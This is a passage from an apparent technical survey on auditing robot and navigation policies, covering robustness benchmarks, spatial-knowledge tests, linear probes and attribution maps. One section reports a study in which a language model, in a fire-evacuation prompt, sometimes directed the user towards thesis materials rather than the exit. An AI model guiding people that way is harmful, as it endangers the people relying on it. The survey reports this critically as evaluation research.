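| Instruction wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
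| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| All tasks | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The policies in the last two columns have nearly the same overall score, but ABot-M0 fails about a third of the time when the camera moves, while the other fails more than two thirds of the time when the arm starts in a new pose. ABot-M0 is therefore the better choice for a robot that begins each job wherever the last one ended, and the other policy is better where staff often remount the camera.

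Other 2026 results are just as uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with changed starting poses, but its method alone does not solve new viewpoints or large rearrangements. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the method raised success under camera changes from 80.2% to 88.4% but added only 0.3 points to a score of 36.3% for changed starting poses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a method that helps with visual changes but leaves the weaknesses in language and starting pose. A high LIBERO score still guarantees little. *PICA-WAM* (2026) lists the recent model Fast-WAM at 97.6% on LIBERO but 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus, with 16.4% when the camera moves.

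So current models' scores no longer generally collapse to zero, but many models still fail badly on particular changes. π0.5's score varies widely with the choice of test. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it at 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, while it scores 62.7% in the tests by Chen and colleagues and 53% on LIBERO-PRO. The set-ups differ, so the gaps between these scores are not exact, but a claim that π0.5 is or isn't "robust" still means little without the name of the test and the results for each factor.

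### How strong the change is

Testing a change at only one strength doesn't show whether a policy fails under a slight disturbance or only under an extreme one. Chen and colleagues tested seven models with 22 changes at three strengths each, including faults that LIBERO-Plus leaves out, such as delayed motor commands and errors in the robot's estimate of where its hand is. Across all runs with changes, the models' success rates ranged from 39.7% to 62.7%, compared with 79% to 97% without changes.

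Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, leaving the models with an average of only a third of their usual success. Other changes affected some models far more than others. When one distracting clause was added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.5%, while five of the seven models kept at least 60% of their usual success. As motion blur increased across three strengths, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 56% to 26.5% to 2%, while TBD-VLA's stayed near 65%.

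In some cases a stronger change did less harm. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one irrelevant object added to the scene, 82% with three, and 93% with five. Chen and colleagues warn that a small reversal can come from chance, particular tasks, or a disturbance that happens to help. With 200 runs for each number of objects, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17.5-point rise.

The results for the mildest changes also look odd. Compressing the camera image slightly, to JPEG quality 90, lowered π0.5's score by 22.5 points and GR00T N1.7's by 33.5, although few people would notice the difference. For 18 of the 22 changes, π0.5 scored between 68% and 76% at the mildest strength. A loss this uniform may come from the test set-up. If π0.5 failed one whole suite out of four in the changed runs and was otherwise unaffected, it would score about 73%, which is three quarters of its 97% score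 without changes. A time limit too short for the Long suite could cause this if it applied only to the changed runs. Running the perturbation software with the strength set to zero would show whether the software itself causes a loss.

### Navigation with faulty sensors and reworded routes

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation systems in simulated buildings. Three follow written routes (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid), and four search for a named object (VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL). The tests covered eight faults in the colour image (such as blur, poor light and dropped frames), four faults in the depth sensor for systems that use one, and five ways of altering a written instruction.

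VLFM was the least affected by image faults, keeping 94% of its success rate on average. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which rely on the colour image alone, kept 62% and 64% of theirs on RxR, one of the two route-following datasets. But when Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the depth readings, VLFM's success rate fell from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%, while WMNav's fell only from 55% to 49%. A buyer who saw only the image results might choose VLFM without knowing that a noisy depth sensor can disable it.

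Jiang and colleagues suggest that systems fail when their design relies heavily on depth. That is plausible for VLFM and L3MVN, but it fits ETPNav poorly. ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone, yet the same noise lowered its success on RxR only from 56% to 53%. Missing depth readings lowered it to 37%. The type of depth fault seems to matter as well as how much the system relies on depth.

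Rewording also did more harm here than it usually does on LIBERO. A language model rewrote each route instruction in several styles, and the professional and formal versions cut success on RxR by 22–26% for NaVid, 31–36% for Uni-NaVid and 37–40% for ETPNav. Putting key words in capitals changed success by at most 2%. One likely reason for the large losses is that a building offers many routes from the same starting point, so a navigation model can't guess its goal from the view as easily as a robot arm at a familiar table can. Formal synonyms may also have contributed by making landmarks harder to recognise, so failing a paraphrase test counts against a policy only if a person could still follow the new wording.

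Changing the language had an even larger effect on Uni-NaVid, whose training instructions were mostly in English. It succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions, 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained on all of these languages, stayed between 54% and 60%.

A small test on a physical robot in a laboratory agreed with the simulation. Uni-NaVid never reached the goal in noisy low light or when frames dropped out. ETPNav reached it, but took about 50 steps instead of 25. Jiang and colleagues report step counts rather than success rates over many runs, so the test gives little idea of how often either system would fail.

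They also compared four remedies, three of them on ETPNav only:

- Data augmentation mixes corrupted images and depth readings into the training data. Keeping one fault throughout an episode worked better than drawing a new one for each frame. ETPNav then kept 92% of its success under image faults and 72% under depth faults.
- In teacher-student distillation, a model trained on corrupted data guides the training of a second one. The second model kept 93% and 85%.
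- Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. They raised the share kept under depth faults from 62% to 89%, but with them ETPNav kept only 33% under image faults.
- A language model can rewrite an instruction into a familiar style before the navigator receives it. A fine-tuned one raised the share kept under altered instructions by 14 to 32 points across the three route-followers.

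The adapters show why a fix needs retesting on every factor, including those it was not meant to change.

### Why a policy fails, and what a pass leaves out

A drop in performance shows that a policy is sensitive to a factor but rarely explains why. If an arm misses a can that someone has moved, the policy may have failed to locate the can, or it may have located the can but failed to produce the new reach. Better training images might fix the first fault but not the second.

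A further experiment can sometimes separate such causes. In the study that lists π0.5 at 84.6%, the researchers gave their own policy a marker showing where the target was. Its success rate dropped after the target moved, even though the marker was still correct, so the fault lay in producing the movement.

Singh and Kanjilal could test their policy, RageVLA, even more directly, because it receives the objects' positions as a separate list. When they shuffled the positions without changing the camera images, success in the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is good evidence that the policy acts on the listed positions. Most VLAs have no such list, so testing whether they use an object's position requires changing their activations, which a later section covers.

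Fei and colleagues investigated why lighting changes barely affected some policies. When they blacked out both the main and wrist cameras, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three policies still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. These policies evidently got much of the information they needed from the wrist camera. A good score on a lighting test may therefore depend on a clean wrist lens, which the test never varies.

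Passing a benchmark also gives no evidence about factors it doesn't test. The seven factors in LIBERO-Plus don't include covering part of the image, which was the most damaging change in the tests by Chen and colleagues. None of the three LIBERO benchmarks with a fixed list of changes puts a person in the scene.

Testing changes one at a time can also understate the risk of combinations, such as a dim room with a slightly displaced camera. If a policy keeps 80% of its usual success under one change and 70% under another, and the effects are independent, it should keep 56% under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and found that it generally did worse than this rule predicts.

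### Training on the changes in the test

Developers can raise a robustness score by training on the same changes the test applies. Fei and colleagues did this openly, using their perturbation software to produce more than 20,000 successful demonstrations and training OpenVLA-OFT on them. The third column of the table shows the results. Success rose by 37 points under camera changes but by less than 9 points under changes to the starting pose, where the policy still failed in about 70% of runs.

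The training is useful if the robot will meet such changes in service. But the test then has the weakness LIBERO had at the start, because the policy is scored under conditions it has practised. A result of 92.8% shows that the policy copes with camera positions like those in its training, but is weaker evidence about disturbances the software does not produce. One version of the augmentation by Jiang and colleagues goes further and gives extra practice on the faults with the lowest scores in an earlier evaluation.

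Singh and Kanjilal moved objects and furniture at random, transferred tasks to other rooms and tables, and paraphrased the instructions. To avoid fitting their policy, RageVLA, to the test, they took no layouts or instructions from LIBERO-PRO. RageVLA averaged 0.55 on moved objects and changed tasks, five times π0.5's average on the leaderboard. This is progress on a weakness the benchmark exposed, though it comes from one training run. The gain still corresponds to the factors they varied. They did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and the policy scored lowest on changed objects in the Long suite.

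Some evidence suggests that training on certain changes carries over to related ones. *PICA-WAM* measures how strongly a visual change disturbs the part of the network that produces actions. Training with altered images reduced this measure from 0.407 to 0.146 for one group of changes and from 0.486 to 0.189 for another, and the benefit extended to types of change not used in training. However, both groups were changes of appearance, and the measure is not a success rate.

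An auditor can ask the developer for a list of every change used in training and report the scores for those changes separately. The auditor should also keep private a few realistic changes drawn from the site where the robot will work, and use them only after the weights are final. If the developer retrains the policy on the failures these changes reveal, the next audit will need new changes.

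## Tests of spatial knowledge, by question and by probe

When an arm misses a can that someone has moved, the policy may or may not have located the can. To find out, a tester can ask the model where the can is or probe its activations. Asking requires only text answers, so it suits closed models and the vision-language models that plan for a robot. Most VLAs and visual navigation models output only movements, so a tester usually has to probe their activations.

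### Questions about routes, turns and exits

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, wrote six tasks in three settings. In the first, the model receives a complete map, typed as a grid of characters, and has to draw a path that avoids the obstacles. In the second, the information is incomplete. Either some cells of the map are question marks, or the model sees photographs taken along a route and has to say which way the camera turned or pick a missing frame from two candidates. In the third, which uses only text, the model works out which way a walker faces after a series of turns or chooses a direction to run in a fire.

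GPT-5 drew a valid path in all 300 runs on complete maps and handled the harder map with unknown cells correctly in 93 of 100. In some of the failures, it moved diagonally, which the rules forbade. It did much worse with photographs, naming the correct turn in 64% of cases. Most of the twelve models on that task scored between 40% and 60%. They tended to answer "right" whichever way the route went, so a score near 50% may reflect no spatial ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct missing frame only 12% of the time, where chance is 50%. Han and colleagues saw models refuse to answer or name options that did not exist, so very low scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format as well as with the route.

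In the harder version of the fire task, the user mentions that important thesis materials are elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to the exit in 67 of 100 runs, to the thesis materials in 32, and in one run to a server room that isn't part of the scenario. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time.

Han and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always safer. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one prompt repeated 100 times, so the 95% interval of 57% to 76% applies only to that wording. An auditor would learn more from running 100 different fire scenarios once each. On the hardest version of the walker task, the newer model scored 100% and the older one 42%. Still, a model that sometimes puts documents ahead of the exit should not guide people out of a building until someone has investigated further.

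### Models that write down their map

Asking a model to write a map tests its spatial knowledge in more detail than asking it to choose an exit, because the tester can compare each object's mapped position with its true one. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models explore three connected simulated rooms containing twelve objects. At each step the model could turn, look around or move to something it saw, and then wrote down the coordinates and facing direction of every object seen so far. A parallel version replaced the images with descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near".

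They score positions with

(K/N) · e^(−RMSE/L)

where K is the number of objects the model placed, N is the number in the scene, RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the positions, and L measures the size of the layout. A model that places nine of twelve objects with a typical error of a quarter of L scores 0.75 × 0.78, or 58%. The overall map score averages this with the accuracy of the directions between objects and of the way each object faces.

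GPT-5.2's final maps scored 80% when it worked from text and 32% when it worked from images. Gemini 3 Pro's scored 81% and 52%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in extracting information from the images. Working from images, GPT-5.2 got an object's facing direction right 20% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 32%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Both models also replaced correct map entries with wrong ones at later steps.

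It is less clear whether models use anything like their written maps to answer questions. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true map, the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so the format holds the necessary information. Better maps also went with better answers. In the image version, the correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, so map quality accounts for roughly a third to two fifths of the variation in scores. But when the models had to write the map before answering, they did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues infer that the internal representation is richer than the written one. The models may instead answer directly from the stored images and be misled when they first write out a faulty map.

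Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and let the models look again. GPT-5.2 kept the old facing direction for 69% of the turned objects when working from images, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 51%. When the models worked from text, the figures were 6% and 8%. A hospital robot that keeps a map for weeks would need to pass a test like this, since staff move beds and trolleys every day.

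*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) applied the map test to newer models in a simulated evacuation. Eleven vision-language models each steered a simulated robot through 16 buildings during an alarm, recorded the objects they found, named the safest room for people to gather in, and explained the choice. In one version, a program stored the map. In another, the model had to rely on its own record of the conversation, so the experimenters could distinguish objects it never wrote down from objects it later forgot. Without the stored map, the open-weight models' final maps included 29% of the objects they had seen, down from 56%. Objects never written down account for 15 points of that loss, and forgotten ones for 12.

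The table shows the three closed models. A choice counts as sound if no other room the robot had entered was better on at least one criterion and at least as good on the rest. The four criteria are hazards, keeping corridors free, access and space. The last two columns come from the runs with a stored map.

| Model | Seen objects on the final map, stored by a program | The same, from the model's own record | Sound choices (random choice in brackets) | Checkable claims in the explanation that were true |
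|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 88% | 74% (42%) | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 43% | 64% (51%) | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64% | 59% | 55% (53%) | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon made the best maps and choices but gave the least accurate reasons, so an auditor who judged the three models by their explanations would rank it last. GPT-6 Sol's choices were barely better than picking at random among the rooms it had entered. To limit costs, La Malfa and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it low for Gemini 4 Argon, so all three might do better in normal use.

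To test what the choice depended on, they then swapped the name of the chosen room with that of another room in the model's notes, left the objects, doors and camera image unchanged, and asked for the decision again. Open-weight models moved to the room that now had the old name in 33% of runs, compared with 9% when they received the same prompt twice. For closed models the figures were 22% and 5%, though Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect. The robot's job is to report what is in the room. A room's name is a reasonable clue to that, since kitchens tend to contain stoves, but a model that relies on the name could send people into an office where someone has left a gas cylinder.

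### Matching a phrase to an object

Testers score how well a model grounds a phrase such as "the red mug behind the kettle" by marking the correct image region by hand and computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the region the model picks. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

For a 3D box the formula uses volumes instead, and the same relative error lowers the score more. Suppose a predicted square has the right size but is off by 20% of its width both sideways and upwards. Its IoU is 0.64/1.36, or 0.47. A cube that is off by 20% in all three directions scores 0.512/1.488, or 0.34. Both predictions would pass at a threshold of 0.25 and fail at 0.5, so auditors should state the threshold along with the score.

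*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 80 vision-language models on 6,661 annotated examples in 23 tasks. Its object-finding images contain several similar objects, so a category name is not enough to identify the right one. Sometimes several objects match the phrase, and sometimes none does. The cases with no match are useful for testing robots because arms in the LIBERO-PRO tests closed their grippers on an empty spot. Most models performed well below humans on complex targets, and many had trouble identifying which part of a tool to use or which objects were touching. Models built for robots had no clear advantage over general ones.

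Shan and colleagues also measured how much grounding errors affect a robot's grasping. They connected two general models to a grasping program in a simulator and ran 100 trials per condition. When the instruction used a plain name such as "cookie box", Gemini 3 located the target in 80% of trials, and the arm picked it up in 75% when it received a refined outline of the object. When the instruction instead described the same targets with phrases such as "the red object pointed to by the scissors", those rates fell to 45.5% and 44%. Given the correct region, the arm succeeded 90% of the time with either kind of phrase, so the drop came from grounding.

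A grounding score can also understate how often a robot will grasp the right object. With the harder phrases, GPT-5.2 located the target in only 14% of trials, but the arm grasped the right object in 26%. A region that overlaps the target too little to count as correct can still be accurate enough to guide the gripper.

### Answers that do not need the image

Some questions about a scene are easy to answer without seeing it. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that the answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about videos of rooms. CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

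The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the images. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) reports this baseline for *Ego3D-Bench*, a test of driving-style scenes from several cameras. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with images and 53.8% without, and chance was about 37%, so the images added only 5 of the roughly 21 points above chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SpatialEval, on which some models scored higher without images.

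This check measures only what a model can already guess. A model that later trains on similar questions may learn to guess much better. To estimate how much, Brown and colleagues split the test questions into five parts, trained a small language model on the text and answers of four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating the process so that each part was held out once. Without any images, the model's score on VSI-Bench rose from 24.7% to 42.7%.

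The same thing can happen in ordinary development. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so much of the gain could have come from better guessing rather than better spatial ability. They then removed the 54% of test questions that were easiest to guess. On the rest, the same training added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so guessing still played a part.

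How much a model gains by guessing from the text depends on the benchmark. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), training on a large set of spatial questions raised one model's score on VSI-Bench from 42.1% to 60.9%, and training on the text alone raised it to 50.2%. On MMSI-Bench, the full training raised the score from 28.0% to 36.4%, but training on the text alone raised it only to 28.2%. *MindCube* (2025) instead replaces the images with written captions. Scores fell, which suggests that the captions leave out something the questions need. This control can't measure guessing alone, because the captions still describe the scene.

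For a grounding test, an auditor should also hide the phrase but keep the image. If the model still marks the right mug, perhaps because it is the largest object or is in the middle of the picture, the test does not show that the model understood the words.

### How a linear probe works

A tester who wants to read a fact from a policy's activations first needs many examples with known answers. Suppose the fact is whether the nearest door is on the robot's left. The tester runs the policy in a simulator, which knows where the doors are, and saves the activations from one layer at each step as a list of numbers h. The tester then trains a probe of the form

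p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the door is on the left, w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the policy unchanged. To read a quantity such as the distance to the door, the tester drops σ and fits w · h + b to the true distances.

Auditors use a simple probe because a large network trained on the same activations might compute the door's position from traces of the image. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so when it recovers the position, the model being audited has already done most of the computation.

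A high score can still mislead in several ways. With 3,072 activations and no more than 3,073 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of yes-or-no labels perfectly, even meaningless ones. The tester therefore has to score it on new examples, which should come from buildings not used to train the probe. Two frames taken a second apart in one corridor are almost the same example, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the corridor.

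Random labels help detect this kind of memorising. The tester gives each room an arbitrary label, trains a second probe on those labels, and tests it on new frames from the same rooms. If the second probe does well, the activations identify the rooms and the probe has memorised a label for each. The first probe may have got its score on the real fact in the same way.

Another control applies the probe to an untrained network with the same design but random weights. A door on the left changes different pixels from a door on the right, and some of that difference survives random processing, so only the improvement over the untrained network reflects what the policy learned. The tester should also report how often the most common answer is correct. If the door is on the left in 70% of frames, a probe with 72% accuracy is only slightly better than always answering "left".

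### Maps in the memory of navigation agents

Early work on navigation agents used several of these controls. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied agents that search simulated rooms for an object or travel to a given point. Their method, iSEE, trains sets of decision trees to predict facts from the agent's activations, such as whether the target is visible, which nearby spots the agent can reach, and where it has already been. They compared trained agents with untrained ones and tested the predictions in separate rooms. Decision trees can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can, so their success is weaker evidence that the network represents a fact in a simple form.

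Dwivedi and colleagues found that object-search agents encode reachable locations and their visit history, while point-goal agents encode progress towards the target and rely less on what they see. To give the probes enough examples of rare events, they recorded activations along routes driven by people, who collided with things and made mistakes on purpose because the trained agents rarely did. An auditor would also want to check that the readings hold on routes the agent chooses itself. Disabling certain single units changed behaviour dramatically, but removing 10% of the units had no effect on performance, so a probe can find information in a unit that the agent doesn't need.

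Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without cameras. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls, but almost never reached it without memory of earlier steps.

A linear probe predicted from the agent's memory whether the last move had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on new data. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory were enough for 96% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare these results with 50% for random guessing, which is the right baseline only if about half of the examples were collisions.

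They also trained a larger network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip. In houses that neither network had seen in training, its plans had an average IoU of 32.5% with the true layout. Plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent that followed the same paths averaged 12.5%. The drawing network fills in some of the plan from patterns it learned in training, such as a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed. The comparison with the untrained agent helps account for this, because its drawing network could learn the same patterns in house layouts.

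To test whether the stored information could guide movement, the team copied the finished agent's memory into a second blind agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same trip. The second agent's SPL was 85%, compared with 63% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points of improvement came from the contents of the memory. The rest came from something else, such as the second agent's own training.

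The result most relevant to today's robots may be that Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a map when they tried to draw floor plans from the memory of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that these agents don't need a map because a camera gives them easier ways to navigate. An auditor therefore can't assume that a camera-equipped robot has a map of the ward just because it gets around well. But a failed probe doesn't prove that there is no map, since the network may store one in a form the probe can't read.

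### Why answers, activations and movements can disagree

A model may answer questions about a place well and still navigate it badly. *Lost on Campus* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight vision-language model, on both tasks. Its answers were close to chance without images and substantially better with them, so the questions did test vision. But in 1,500 navigation episodes, it finished within 2.5 metres of the goal only 10% of the time and within 5 metres 34% of the time. Completing a route takes many correct judgements in a row, rather than the one needed to answer a question. The gap can be wider in a robot that combines a planner with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because one network answers the questions and another moves the arm.

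The opposite problem occurs in VLAs, where probes can read the instruction from policies that often ignore it, as a later section explains. An intervention that improves a model's answers also doesn't prove that the model uses the image. In an experiment by Liao and colleagues (2026), cited in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, such an improvement remained after a blank grey picture replaced the image.

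An auditor can look for these gaps by testing answers and movements at the same moments. Suppose the auditor stops the supply-room robot at 100 junctions, asks where the corridor to the supply room is, and then lets it continue. The robot answers correctly at 90 junctions and turns correctly at 80. If the answers and turns are unrelated, it should turn correctly at about 8 of the 10 junctions where it answered wrongly. If the turns depend on the knowledge the question tests, it should get most of those 10 turns wrong.

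If the policy has no text output, the tester can use a probe's readings instead of answers. Either way, finding that the answer or reading is wrong at the same junctions as the turn doesn't prove that the two are linked, because a dark or cluttered junction can cause both errors separately. To rule that out, the tester has to change something at a junction the robot normally handles well, for example by covering the sign that the answer depends on, and check whether the turn changes too.

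## Maps of which inputs drive an action

Covering a sign tests whether a robot's turn depends on that sign. An attribution map estimates how much the turn depends on each image region and word in the input, so an auditor can use it to look for shortcuts nobody has thought of. For example, a robot sent to a supply room might respond to the fire extinguisher by the door instead of the sign.

Early results gave testers good reason to check whether VLN models use their camera images. In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) trained two leading models with and without images. In buildings used for training, images raised one model's success rate from 36.1% to 62.8%. In unfamiliar buildings, that model scored 40.5% with images and 39.7% without, and the other model did better without them. Agents in the simulator moved between fixed points, so they could follow "turn left at the couch"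 without seeing the couch if the route had only one left turn. Hu and colleagues trained the versions without images separately, so their result doesn't show that the versions with images ignored them, and a tester would have to examine those versions directly to find out.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

The map that takes the least compute comes from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others in a layer and are available from a single run. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) found that agents' attention to images and text was unbalanced. However, Makowski and colleagues note that it is an open question whether attention maps alone can explain a decision.

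A large attention weight shows that a layer took a lot of information from one image patch, but not what that information was or whether later layers used it to choose the action. Layers also mix information between tokens, so deep in the network, the weight on a patch no longer reflects that part of the scene alone. The next section returns to this problem with the masking tests in VLA-Trace.

### Blurring parts of the input

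A more direct method is to change the input and measure how the action changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this with the interventional significance score (ISS), which they compute as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original image and record its action.
2. Lay a coarse grid over the image, keep each cell sharp with probability p, and blur the rest.
3. Run the policy on the altered image and compute δ, the squared difference between the new action and the original one.
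4. Repeat this N times with new random grids, and give each region the average δ from the runs in which it was blurred.

As a formula, the score of region i is

S(i) = Σₖ δₖ(1 − mₖ(i)) / (N(1 − p))

where mₖ(i) is 1 if the region stayed sharp in run k and 0 if it was blurred. The denominator is the expected number of runs that blur the region.

For navigation, Makowski and colleagues compare the predicted paths:

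δ = (1/h) Σⱼ [MSE(aⱼ, ãⱼ) + λ∠(φⱼ, φ̃ⱼ)]

Here h is the number of predicted steps, aⱼ and φⱼ are the robot's position and heading after step j, and the tilde marks the values from the altered input. MSE is the mean squared difference, and λ puts turns and distances on a common scale. The same method works for text if the tester deletes words or replaces them with their opposites.

A region can get a positive score without affecting the action. Suppose blurring a door changes the action by 1, blurring a wall changes nothing, and each is blurred independently in half the runs. The door scores 1, and the wall scores 0.5 because the door is also blurred in half of the runs that blur the wall. Subtracting the average change over all runs, 0.5, gives the door 0.5 and the wall 0. Raw scores are still useful for ranking regions.

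The method also assumes that the policy has one main course of action. If an arm could reach around a bowl on either side, a trivial change to the image might switch it from one side to the other, and the blurred region would get a high score. Blurring can also produce images unlike any in the training data, so the policy's action may change partly because of the blur itself. Mapping one decision of π0.5 with 100 altered images took 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary run. That is acceptable in an audit but too slow for a moving robot.

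To compare ISS with attention, Zhang and colleagues altered only irrelevant parts of the image in 1,000 episodes and correlated the change in each method's map with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. The comparison is biased towards ISS because its maps are built from changes in action. The attention weights also came from the image encoder, which runs before the image is combined with the instruction, so they would be the same for any instruction.

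### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, measures how the model's confidence in its chosen action changes as an altered input gradually turns back into the original. Makowski and colleagues define the confidence F as the average log-probability of the output tokens. They take N steps from the altered input to the original and compute the gradient at each step, which is the rate at which F changes with each number in the input. The score of token i is approximately

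S(i) ≈ (eᵢ − ẽᵢ) · (1/N) Σₙ ∂F/∂eᵢ

where eᵢ is the token's original list of numbers and ẽᵢ is the altered one.

Averaging over the steps matters because the gradient at the original image can be zero even for a decisive cue. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as a doorway becomes clearer, but reaches 1 when the doorway is only half clear. At full clarity, a small change to the doorway does not change F, so the gradient is zero. Averaging the gradient over the whole path still gives the doorway a score of 1. The sum of all the scores approximates the total change in F, so the tester can compare the two to check the calculation.

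The method needs the network's gradients, so an outsider can't apply it to a closed model. ISS needs only the policy's inputs and actions.

### Token activation maps

A token activation map shows which image patches are associated with a word the model has produced. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start with the activations H of the patches at the end of the network and the weights w that the model uses to score a given output word. The first map is

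Γ = max(0, Hw)

so a patch gets a high value if its activations favour that word. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, however, the map for "fork" also lights up the plate. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a weighted average of the maps for earlier words, scaled to remove as much of the overlap as possible, and filter out isolated specks.

On one captioning model, this raised the overlap between the maps and hand-drawn object outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. When Li and colleagues used the map of a random earlier word as a control, the overlap fell to 6.2%, so the maps do depend on the word. But the method never changes the image, so it doesn't test whether a patch whose activations favour the word "door" caused the robot to turn. Makowski and colleagues found that the maps located stairs and doors well but were diffuse for "move forward", the kind of output an auditor of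 a navigation robot most needs to explain.

### What four navigation models respond to

Makowski and colleagues applied ISS and integrated gradients to CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA at the 200 hand-marked decision points. They measured precision, the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the marked regions. The table shows precision for the top 1% of pixels and results from a separate test that blurred the model's stored images.

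| Model | Precision, ISS | Precision, integrated gradients | Success, no blur | Success, 50% of memory blurred | Success, 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

The baseline for these precision figures is the score of a random map, which equals the share of the image that people marked. The study doesn't report that share, but precision in the top half of the maps is between 0.34 and 0.40, so the marked regions probably cover roughly 20% to 34% of the image. All four models' ISS peaks are therefore better than chance. In the top 30% of pixels, ISS precision is only 0.37 to 0.44, which may not be much better than chance.

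Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to cues a person would call irrelevant as to relevant ones. They suggest that the models may have learned shortcuts or that the training data was too narrow. Another possibility is that the markings left out things a robot needs, such as open floor.

The instruction tests were harder to interpret, and no pattern held for all four models. The team deleted groups of one, three or five words at 100 decision points. At 48% of these points, AwareVLN's action stayed the same whichever words were deleted, compared with 3% for NaVILA. AwareVLN may have inferred the missing words from context or relied on the images. The team also replaced words with their opposites, starting from the beginning of the instruction. CorrectNav and DualVLN responded to later words as the trip went on, while NaVILA responded mainly early in the trip.

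### Sensitivity and success

Navigation models keep some earlier camera images as a memory of the trip. Makowski and colleagues blurred a growing share of these images, starting with the oldest. In the open-loop test, they placed each model along the correct route and measured how much the blur changed its next predicted steps. In the closed-loop test, the model had to complete the trip with the blurred memory.

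AwareVLN's actions changed relatively little in the open-loop test, but its success rate fell from 58.2% to 15.7% when 90% of the memory was blurred. CorrectNav's actions changed substantially, but its success rate fell less, from 56.0% to 35.8%. The success rates match whole numbers of episodes out of 134. With that many episodes, the 95% intervals at the strongest blur are about 10% to 23% for AwareVLN and 28% to 44% for CorrectNav. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although routes through the same building are not fully independent.

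An open-loop score can't show whether the changed action is worse than the original or whether the robot recovers afterwards. A robot that takes a slightly different line down a corridor gets a high sensitivity score and still arrives. Another may change its action only once, at the junction that determines whether it arrives. CorrectNav was trained on its own mistakes, which may help it recover, but the study did not test that explanation separately.

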